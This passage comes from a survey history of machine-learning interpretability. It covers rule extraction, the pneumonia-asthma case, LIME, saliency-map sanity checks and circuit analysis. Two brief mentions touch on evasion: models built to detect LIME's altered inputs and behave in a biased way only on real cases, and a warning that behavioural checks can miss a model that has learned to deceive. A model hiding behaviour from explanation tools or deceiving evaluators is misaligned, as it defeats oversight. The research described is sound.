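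He tested the method on a network that had learned to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table it stood on. One rule the method proved was that the network classified the arm as safe whenever the second joint's angle was at most 90.5° and the third's was at most 27.3°, whatever the other three angles were. This rule alone covered 17.1% of all possible combinations.

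On average, 11 rules covered more than half of the combinations, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so no finite number of box-shaped regions can match it exactly. The proofs took a lot of computing, and because the program analysed each layer of weights separately, it could fail to prove a rule that was true. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules.

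A proof of this kind applies only to the network, so an arm that follows a proved rule can still hit the table if the network incorrectly predicts where the tip will go.

### Light on, car gone

Without a proof that they always agree, two models can match on every input checked and still depend on different things. Suppose a network predicts whether a family is out from the porch light alone, and a surrogate predicts it from the car alone. If the light was on exactly when the car was gone on all 100 recorded evenings, the two models could give the same answer for every evening.

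| Light | Car | Evenings on record | Network's answer | Surrogate's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Gone | 30 | Out | Out |
| Off | There | 70 | Home | Home |
| On | There | 0 | Out | Home |
| Off | Gone | 0 | Home | Out |

The surrogate's fidelity is 100% on the recorded combinations but zero on the two missing ones. If the family installs an automatic light that comes on at dusk, the network will predict every evening that they are out. Someone who had studied the surrogate would expect the new light to make no difference.

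TREPAN would probably have detected the problem while growing its tree. It chooses the value of each variable separately, so 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of its made-up evenings would be one of the missing combinations. The disadvantage is that some made-up inputs may be impossible, such as a pregnant man, and part of a small tree may describe what the network does with them. Craven and Shavlik's published fidelity figures don't test whether a surrogate uses the wrong variable, because they come from real examples held back from the same data, on which such a surrogate could still have a perfect score.

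High average agreement can also hide disagreement concentrated in a small group. If a surrogate agrees with a network on 98% of patients, the other 2% could be spread evenly among the patients, or they could include everyone with a particular disease.

### Why pneumonia patients with asthma did well

In the mid-1990s, a Pittsburgh project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Low-risk patients could recover at home, where treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable, and the rest would go to hospital.

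Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For the intended use, the important error rate was the share of patients predicted to survive who had died. Among the 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model, fewer than 1.5% had died. Across the range the researchers examined, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

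The models differed much more in size. The neural network used all 46 medical variables and had about 600 weights. One of the simplest models used nine variables and ten numbers, few enough to fit on a paper form.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's best-known finding, which the 1997 paper does not mention. Rich Caruana had worked on the original study. A program that learned if-then rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals considered them to be in such danger that they usually admitted them straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If doctors had relied on this rule to send asthmatic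 patients home, those patients would have missed the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The data in the 1997 paper covered only hospital patients, so Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. They pointed out that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but such a trial would be unethical because some very sick people would end up at home. In Pearl's terms, the models had learned from observing asthma under the usual treatment, while their planned use was an intervention that would change that treatment.

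The researchers assumed that if the rules contained this pattern, the neural network had learned it too. They knew several ways to fix this fault, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules had missed. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead, which multiplies each finding by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability.

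Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, so being readable did not prevent the mistake. But in that model the mistake was a single negative weight, which someone could find in a list and set to zero or make positive.

The group could have tested the network for the asthma pattern by changing only the asthma input and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. But they would have thought of this test only because they had already seen the pattern in the rules. A surrogate might not have revealed it, because if 5% of the patients had asthma, a tree that ignored asthma could still agree with the network on at least 95% of patients.

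### What the readable model cost

Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one data set, they report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Choosing the model that people could read therefore meant giving up a lot of accuracy.

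These figures match those in a later report on a different group of 2,287 patients, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which predicted death, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. The best model averaged ten neural networks with about 15,000 weights each, and scored 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on 1,601 patients but 0.828 when trained on only 1,200, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that its method of selecting variables caused the drop. A set of 35 learned rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the networks. On the 14,199 patients in the older data, the neural network led logistic regression by only about 0.02. Choosing a readable model therefore sacrificed less predictive performance than the comparison of 0.86 with 0.77 suggests.

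The benefit of using the network is also less certain than it looks. At one setting, doctors following the network would have treated 394 of the 686 test patients at home, while they had sent home only 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home.

### Breiman and his critics

The statistician Leo Breiman thought his colleagues gave up accuracy too readily. His 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, contrasted two groups. Most statisticians assumed that a fairly simple process had produced their data and estimated its details. A much smaller group treated the process as unknown and looked for whatever algorithm predicted best.

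Breiman accepted that the most accurate methods were usually hard to interpret. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own method of combining the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He had heard that doctors would choose logistic regression over a black box of fifty trees because they could interpret it. He argued that this was the wrong way to frame the choice, because people need accurate information about how the variables are related to the outcome, and a model that predicts poorly is a poor source of it. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, a forest had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression, and the two methods identified different variables as important.

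He also argued that a readable equation may be only one of many that fit equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables from 30, and several of the resulting equations may predict almost equally well but imply that different variables matter.

In one of the replies printed with the essay, David Cox objected that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, and that such predictions are hazardous without some understanding of the underlying process. With asthma, for example, the models were right about patients who received the usual care, and greater accuracy on the same records would only have reinforced the pattern in their predictions. Breiman's approach could have shown that asthma was related to survival, but not that intensive care was the reason.

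Bradley Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning the new ones. The odd fall in logistic regression's score in the pneumonia study would fit this warning. Efron also thought that complicated methods were harder to criticise, a worry the pneumonia group shared. Bruce Hoadley, from the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, described a practice that didn't fit neatly into either culture. For decades, the company had looked for scorecards that predicted well but just added up points for each fact about an applicant.

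Neither side could settle the matter in general, because how much accuracy a readable model gives up varies with the task. Breiman was right that people can read a model easily and still learn something false from it, as the weight on asthma shows. The pneumonia group wanted a readable model for a different reason, so that people who knew medicine could find its mistakes before it was used on patients.

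### Rule extraction after the 1990s

Around 2000, many researchers moved from neural networks to random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, which often predicted as well as the networks of the time and were easier to train. As interest in neural networks fell, so did interest in extracting rules from them. Methods that turned each hidden unit into a rule could not be applied to random forests, which have no hidden units.

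TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, and Craven and Shavlik had pointed out that it could imitate other opaque models as well. In 1996 Breiman and Nong Shang worked on a similar idea, growing a single tree to stand in for a whole collection of them. In the 2000s several groups extracted rules from support vector machines. In 2006 Caruana and two colleagues trained small neural networks to copy very large collections of models, but they wanted speed and lower memory use, and nobody expected to be able to read the small networks. Imitating a model to explain it became popular again with LIME, a 2016 method that fits a simple model to the original model's outputs around a single case.

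### Curves that people can edit

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. They used a generalized additive model, a type that statisticians had developed in the 1980s. As *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains, such a model has a separate function for each variable, which can have any shape, and combines the functions in a simple sum. Caruana and colleagues added functions for a few pairs of variables:

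log odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Logistic regression is the special case in which every function is a straight line and there are no pairs. The constant b gives the average risk, which was about one in ten for pneumonia, or −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both who is otherwise average, the total is −0.85, or a probability of about 0.30. A reader can check each contribution on a graph and add them up, much like weights of evidence.

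The pneumonia model had 46 graphs for single variables and ten for pairs. Caruana and colleagues also used the records of almost 200,000 people to build a second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
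| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table does not include the neural network from the 1990s, but that network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, which would put it near 0.86, level with the additive model. On these two tasks, the readable models performed as well as the less readable ones, or nearly as well. Both tasks used tables of medical records, where each column already had a name and a meaning.

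The graph for asthma sloped downwards, clearly showing the old pattern in which asthma appeared to lower the risk. An expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the earlier study had not recognised either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate showed that the database had no recorded values between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently treated that whole range as normal, and the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

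Finding the asthma pattern again was a weak test because Caruana knew to look for it. The patterns for lung disease and chest pain are better evidence that the graphs can reveal something new, although nobody had yet confirmed the explanation. The study also didn't test whether physicians who were new to the model could find its faults. They would probably question a graph in which asthma appeared to protect people, but they could easily miss a harmful pattern that matched their expectations. The model that predicted hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect one by one. Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients.

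Removing asthma from the data and retraining may not fully correct the model, because related variables such as wheezing can take over part of asthma's effect. Editing the asthma graph in the finished model avoids this problem, but the records contain too few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care to show how high the new line should be.

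## Deep networks and new questions, 2012–2019

The additive pneumonia model was readable partly because hospital records already came in columns such as age, temperature and asthma, whereas photographs have no such columns. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a neural network, later known as AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In that year's competition, a combination of five such networks left the correct class out of its five best guesses for 16.4% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Bau calls the result an earthquake for interpretable machine learning. The result showed how much accuracy people could gain by accepting many layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be understood.

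### A promoter and a photograph

One of the biologists' conditions for a promoter was that the letters from 14 to 9 places before the gene's starting point should read TATAAT. Anyone with the sequence can check this, and an M-of-N rule can relax it to require at least four of the six letters to match.

Suppose AlexNet labels a photograph as a dog. A rule in terms of its inputs might begin "if the red value of the pixel in row 80, column 112 is above 0.6". That pixel could be fur in this photograph and grass in the next, and many of the rule's conditions would fail if the dog had stood a little further to the left. "If it has a muzzle and floppy ears, then it is a dog" is a much better rule, but no input represents a muzzle. Some combination of hidden units may respond to muzzles, but researchers would have to find that combination before they could use it in a rule.

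| | Promoter network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| What one input means | A particular letter at a known position | The strength of one colour at one pixel |
| Size of the input | 57 letters | 150,528 numbers |
| Adjustable weights | About 3,000 | About 60 million |
| Names for hidden units | From the biologists' rules | None |

The older methods could not easily solve this problem. M-of-N extraction took its names from hand-written rules, and nobody had written rules for recognising a muzzle from pixels. TREPAN could have queried AlexNet like any other model, but the resulting tree would have tested pixel values.

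### Tracing a response back to the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to find out which patterns made the parts of such a network respond. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply further filters to these maps. After some layers, the network keeps only the strongest response in each small region. Zeiler and Fergus traced a response backwards as follows:

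1. Run a photograph through the network and record where the strongest response in each region was.
2. Keep one response in the layer of interest and set the others in that layer to zero.
3. Put each value back at its recorded position, replace negative values with zero, and apply the layer's filters in reverse.
4. Repeat for each earlier layer until the result is an image.

They did this for the nine strongest responses of each map they examined. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. One map in the fifth layer responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common. The reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

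The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve the network. As with MYCIN's RULE command, the system's builders were the first to benefit from seeing inside it. Many of AlexNet's first-layer filters picked up either very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between, and moving those filters four pixels at a time had created false patterns in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters and moved them two pixels at a time, which reduced the top-five error of a single network from 18.2% to 16.5%.

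A pattern that strongly activates part of a network may still have little effect on the network's output. To test this, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the output changed. Hiding a pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if a ball was still visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball". In another photograph, the most strongly activated feature map in the fifth layer responded to faces, but covering the dog changed the output most. Sanger's contribution analysis had addressed the same problem in small networks.

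The reconstructions are harder to judge. They use positions recorded from a particular photograph, so they resemble part of that photograph, and a viewer can't easily tell how much of the picture comes from the network. The 2018 review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* describes a major limitation of such work in general, that the interpretation usually rests on visual inspection by the method's own authors.

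### A cell for quotation marks

Researchers found recognisable units in language networks too. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. These networks were like Elman's, but with added memory cells whose contents the network could keep, change or erase at each step.

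One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, comments or brackets. The quotation cell worked over a passage of about 230 characters, although training had carried errors back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell had first learned from short quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

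The network was trained without labels for quotations, so this is good evidence that training can produce a unit with a simple meaning. But the researchers had looked through the cells for recognisable patterns and printed selected examples. They also didn't switch the quotation cell off to see whether the network would then fail to close a quotation. Like Elman's plots, their pictures show that the information was present but not that the network used it.

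Barez and colleagues describe both studies as early, largely manual work in mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that later experiments found some recognisable units that affect behaviour, but that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Researchers now look for features spread across many units and for the circuits that connect them.

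### A gradient for every pixel

Backpropagation calculates how the error would change with each weight. The same arithmetic can calculate how the score for a class would change with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to draw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which a network's score is most sensitive. If S is the score for a class and I the image, the brightness of the map at row i and column j is

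M(i, j) = max over colours k of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, k)|.

A bright point on the map means a tiny change in that pixel would change the score a lot. The calculation needs only one backward pass, and the maps often highlighted the right object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with an error rate of 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%. They had trained their network only on class labels, whereas the winner had used images with the objects marked.

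The map does not show how much each pixel contributed to the score. Suppose an image has two pixels and the score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The map gives the first pixel a brightness of 3 and the second a brightness of 2, yet the first adds nothing to the score and the second lowers it by 2. Because the map uses absolute values, it also doesn't show that the two weights have opposite signs.

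The gradient can miss important pixels. If the score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both pixels are at 0.9, a tiny change in either has no effect. The map is blank, although setting both pixels to zero would reduce the score from 1 to 0. INSITE had a similar problem when two monitors gave the same information.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network is sensitive to. A bright patch on a dog's head could mean that the network detects ears, fur or a collar.

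### Explaining one prediction with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, returned to the surrogate model but asked less of it. TREPAN's tree had to imitate a network on every input. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", has to match the original only around a single case. It works as follows:

1. Divide the case into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
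2. Make thousands of altered versions by removing random parts. In an image, grey out the removed patches.
3. Run each version through the original model and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
4. Give each version a weight π that falls as it becomes less like the original.
5. Choose a small number of parts, often ten, and find the weights for them that best predict the recorded probabilities.
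6. Show the user the parts and their weights.

In step 5, LIME looks for a weighted sum g that keeps the following total small, where f is the original model and the sum runs over the altered versions:

Σ π × (f − g)².

Suppose a model judges whether a two-word review, "not bad", is positive.

| Text | Model's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| no words | 0.5 |

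If all four versions count equally, the best fit gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0. If the empty text barely counts because it is least like the original, the weights approach 0.7 and 0.4, and "bad" becomes a reason to call the review positive. That is right for small changes to this review, since deleting "bad" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.8 to 0.4. But a sum of separate weights can't express that "not" reverses the effect of "bad", and the explanation depends on how similarity between texts is defined.

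Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words for any text, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words. They then examined a classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers. One such word, "Posting", appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were about atheism.

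On ordinary web pages about religion, this classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0%, although it had done worse on the original posts. Most of the people recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, could pick the better classifier after reading explanations of how the two classifiers labeled a few posts.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them.

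| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These experiments tested whether explanations help people reject a bad system, which the trials with auditors and with ALARM did not. The husky study is limited because the students saw no good classifier. Some may have become more suspicious simply because the researchers asked the same questions twice. The experiment with web pages is stronger evidence because people had to choose between two classifiers.

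LIME also shares TREPAN's difficulty with made-up inputs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected LIME's altered cases and made biased decisions only on real ones. LIME then tended to attribute the biased decisions to innocuous variables.

LIME is still widely used, but people who apply it to language models often change how it alters the text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variations, because deleting single words produces broken sentences and unstable explanations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to remove whole sentences. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) runs the altered prompts through a smaller open model to avoid repeatedly querying a large closed one. This saves money, but the resulting weights describe how the small model depends on the prompt, which may differ from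 how the large model does.

### Scrambling the weights

By 2018 researchers had many saliency methods to choose from and often judged them by how sensible the maps looked. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which produced particularly sharp maps by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a new network on the same images with the labels shuffled. This network could memorise the wrong labels but not learn how the images related to the right ones. A map that stays the same in either test can't help anyone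 find a fault in the network.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels are zero, so the map is blank there whatever the weights are. The digit therefore remains visible after the weights are scrambled, though the signs of the values inside it change. Shultz and Elman had run into a similar problem with their spirals.

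Passing the test does not make a map faithful, because random noise that changed with the weights would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the images used. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object and ignore the other. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version. The result can also depend on how the maps are compared. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses Adebayo and colleagues' test but omits one common measure of similarity, because some of the image's structure survives the scrambling and can keep the score misleadingly high.

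Saliency maps remain common in medical imaging, where a doctor may take a bright spot on a tumour as a sign that the network has detected it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven methods on a network that classifies breast scans. The researchers removed the parts of each scan that a map ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Lower scores meant better maps. When they blacked out the parts, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random ranking scored 0.355. When they made the network ignore the parts instead, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The black patches were so unlike anything in a real scan that they probably disrupted the network wherever they appeared, which hid the difference between a good map and a random one.

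Different methods also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that researchers should report them. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger networks did not consistently yield better explanations.

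### DARPA pays for explanations

In 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a four-year programme on explainable AI. The agency wanted learning systems that stayed accurate and that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage. Eleven teams worked on explanations, some for systems that analysed data such as images and video, and others for autonomous systems such as simulated robots. Their approaches included training deep networks to have more explainable features, building models that were readable from the start, and fitting surrogate models to opaque ones. Chari, Gruen and colleagues note in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) that people had come to associate the abbreviation XAI with this programme.

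Another team studied the psychology of explanation. Its members included William Clancey, who had found the gaps in MYCIN's rules four decades earlier. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the literature for the programme in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). They asked researchers to describe their participants, instructions and control conditions as fully as psychologists do. They also recommended measuring how well the person and the machine performed together, and asking users to predict the system's answers or look for its faults.

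The teams ran user studies with more than 10,000 participants, most of them online. David Gunning, who had set up the programme, and three colleagues assessed the results in a 2021 retrospective. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single method suited every user and task.

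The preference for explanations matches what physicians had said in Teach and Shortliffe's survey. The findings about performance are more useful because they identify when an explanation is worth a user's time. But they came from separate experiments with different systems, and some were based on only one or two teams, so they are better for designing new studies than as general laws.

### What does interpretable mean?

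Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some wanted reasons to trust a model, while others wanted to discover causes, check for fairness or know whether the model would work under new conditions. A model that meets one of these aims may not meet another.

Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations that people produce after the fact. Transparency can mean that a person is able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, understand each part separately, or know that the training procedure will reach a solution. The readmission model with more than 4,000 terms meets the second standard but not the first. A small neural network might be easier to work through than this model, so Lipton rejected the common assumption that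 simple types of model are always more interpretable.

Lipton did not propose a single definition. Engineers may have built useful tools without one, but they can't tell whether an explanation has worked unless they say what it is for. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still found it necessary to distinguish interpretability, explanation and attribution, because researchers often use the words interchangeably.

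### How people explain things to one another

Tim Miller's objection was that researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which first circulated in 2017, reviewed more than 250 publications, many of them from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller drew four main conclusions:

- People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another.
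- They select a few causes from a very large number.
- They explain in conversation, taking account of what the listener knows.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

A physician who asks why a program chose penicillin may want to know why it did not choose tetracycline. An accurate list of every fact that favoured penicillin might not answer that question, because many of those facts might also favour tetracycline.

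Clancey, Moore and Paris had already tried to fit explanations to what the listener knew. Miller's criticism therefore applies better to the new work on deep networks, which had largely started again without drawing on that earlier work. His findings describe which explanations people accept, and people can accept a short, well-chosen explanation that is false. The findings are a good guide to presenting an explanation once someone has established that it is faithful.

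### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin thought that explaining black box models was often the wrong approach. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that a separate explanation can't match the original model in every case without being just as complicated. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, which may include a particular defendant's or patient's case.

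Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin and colleagues found a short set of rules that predicted arrests within two years about as accurately as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for anyone else.

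Rudin argued that readable models don't generally have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns. Breiman had taken the existence of many equally good models as a warning against believing any one of them, but Rudin saw it as a reason to expect that at least one would be simple.

Geoffrey Hinton made the opposing case in 2020 by asking people to imagine choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain itself and a human surgeon who cures 80% and can. Alex John London had similarly pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do. Both arguments depend on reliable evidence that a system is accurate in the conditions where it will be used. There was no such evidence for the pneumonia models in the case of asthmatic patients sent home.

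People may also fail to notice the faults in a model they can read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked thousands of people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its answers, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it and were worse at spotting some of its large mistakes. Too much detail seemed to distract them. This weakens the hope that ordinary users will catch a readable model's errors, though it doesn't undermine Rudin's point that experts can inspect such a model before anyone uses it.

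Photographs are the hardest case for Rudin's argument. She and her colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and shows those comparisons with its answer. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the network could treat two patches as similar when people saw no resemblance, because it compares them by internal features that have no names.

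In 2024, Bau found that people still used decision trees and additive models for problems with a few variables whose meaning people understand. Newer programs put Rudin's argument into practice by searching for the best small tree or by letting users choose from a set of trees that are nearly as good. Image and language models start from pixels and pieces of text, so this approach can't be used for them unless someone first finds meaningful features inside the models.

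## From single decisions to internal mechanisms, 2020–2026

Saliency maps and LIME explain one answer at a time. From about 2020, a growing number of researchers asked instead what a trained network had learned and how it worked step by step, much as Hinton and Elman had asked about their small networks. Olah called this reverse engineering in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, and noted that interpretability research generally had a different aim. The slides compare a network to a program whose variables have lost their definitions, leaving lines such as "is_wheel = ???". A researcher has to work out what each unit stands for before they can make sense of the weights between units.

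The motive changed too. MYCIN's builders wanted physicians to accept good advice, and DARPA wanted users to trust a system neither too much nor too little. The new work was usually not aimed at a particular user. One motive was scientific. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared the work to biologists' first use of microscopes. The other motive was safety. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes a 2021 paper in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering might help people anticipate "the safety problems of powerful future models". Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour, and Barez and colleagues warn that such checks can miss a model that has learned to deceive. They treat it as an open question whether understanding a model's workings makes it safer.

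### Windows above wheels

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, and described it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's neurons (now the usual term for hidden units). The simplest feature is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

One neuron in the second half of the network responds to cars. It gets its input from neurons in the previous layer, including some that respond to windows and some that respond to wheels, and the weights depend on position. Windows excite the car neuron if they are near the top of the region it covers and inhibit it if they are near the bottom. Wheels do the reverse. These invented weights have the same pattern:

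| | Weight near the top | Weight near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

If the threshold is 3, the neuron turns on for a car, which has windows above wheels and so totals 2 + 2 = 4. It stays off for a bicycle, which has wheels at the bottom but no windows and totals 2. It also stays off for an office block with windows at the top and bottom, which totals 1, and for an upside-down car, which totals −2.

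The circuit comes close to the rule "if there are windows above wheels, then it is a car". The rule's conditions are neurons with their own circuits, so a researcher can trace the rule back towards edges and curves.

All of this depends on naming the neurons correctly, and a few pictures are weak evidence for a name. Olah and colleagues therefore gave seven kinds of evidence for their best-studied features, a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. They generated images to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. They looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most, tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one neuron's response faded and the next one's grew. They also examined the weights that produced the responses and the later neurons that used them. Finally, they set all the weights of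 a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original, which would be unlikely if the explanation were badly wrong.

They wanted statements about circuits to be falsifiable in the same way, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. But each statement covers only a tiny part of a network, and even in the curve circuit they didn't know what many of the smaller weights did. They also suspected that different networks form the same features and circuits, but admitted that their evidence was anecdotal.

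Some neurons had several meanings. One responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons, as researchers call them, make circuits much harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between their meanings.

Olah and colleagues found a possible explanation for such mixtures in the car circuit. The car neuron's output went to several neurons in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs, and no neuron in that layer was dedicated to cars. They proposed that this arrangement, which they called superposition, saved space, and that later layers could still tell whether a car or a dog was present as long as the two rarely appeared in the same place.

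### Three features in two units

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce it. Their small networks had to squeeze a list of features x into a smaller number of units h and then recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants, which can be zero here.

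The best way to represent three equally important, rarely present features in two units is to assign them directions that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. These directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To recover a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the two results.

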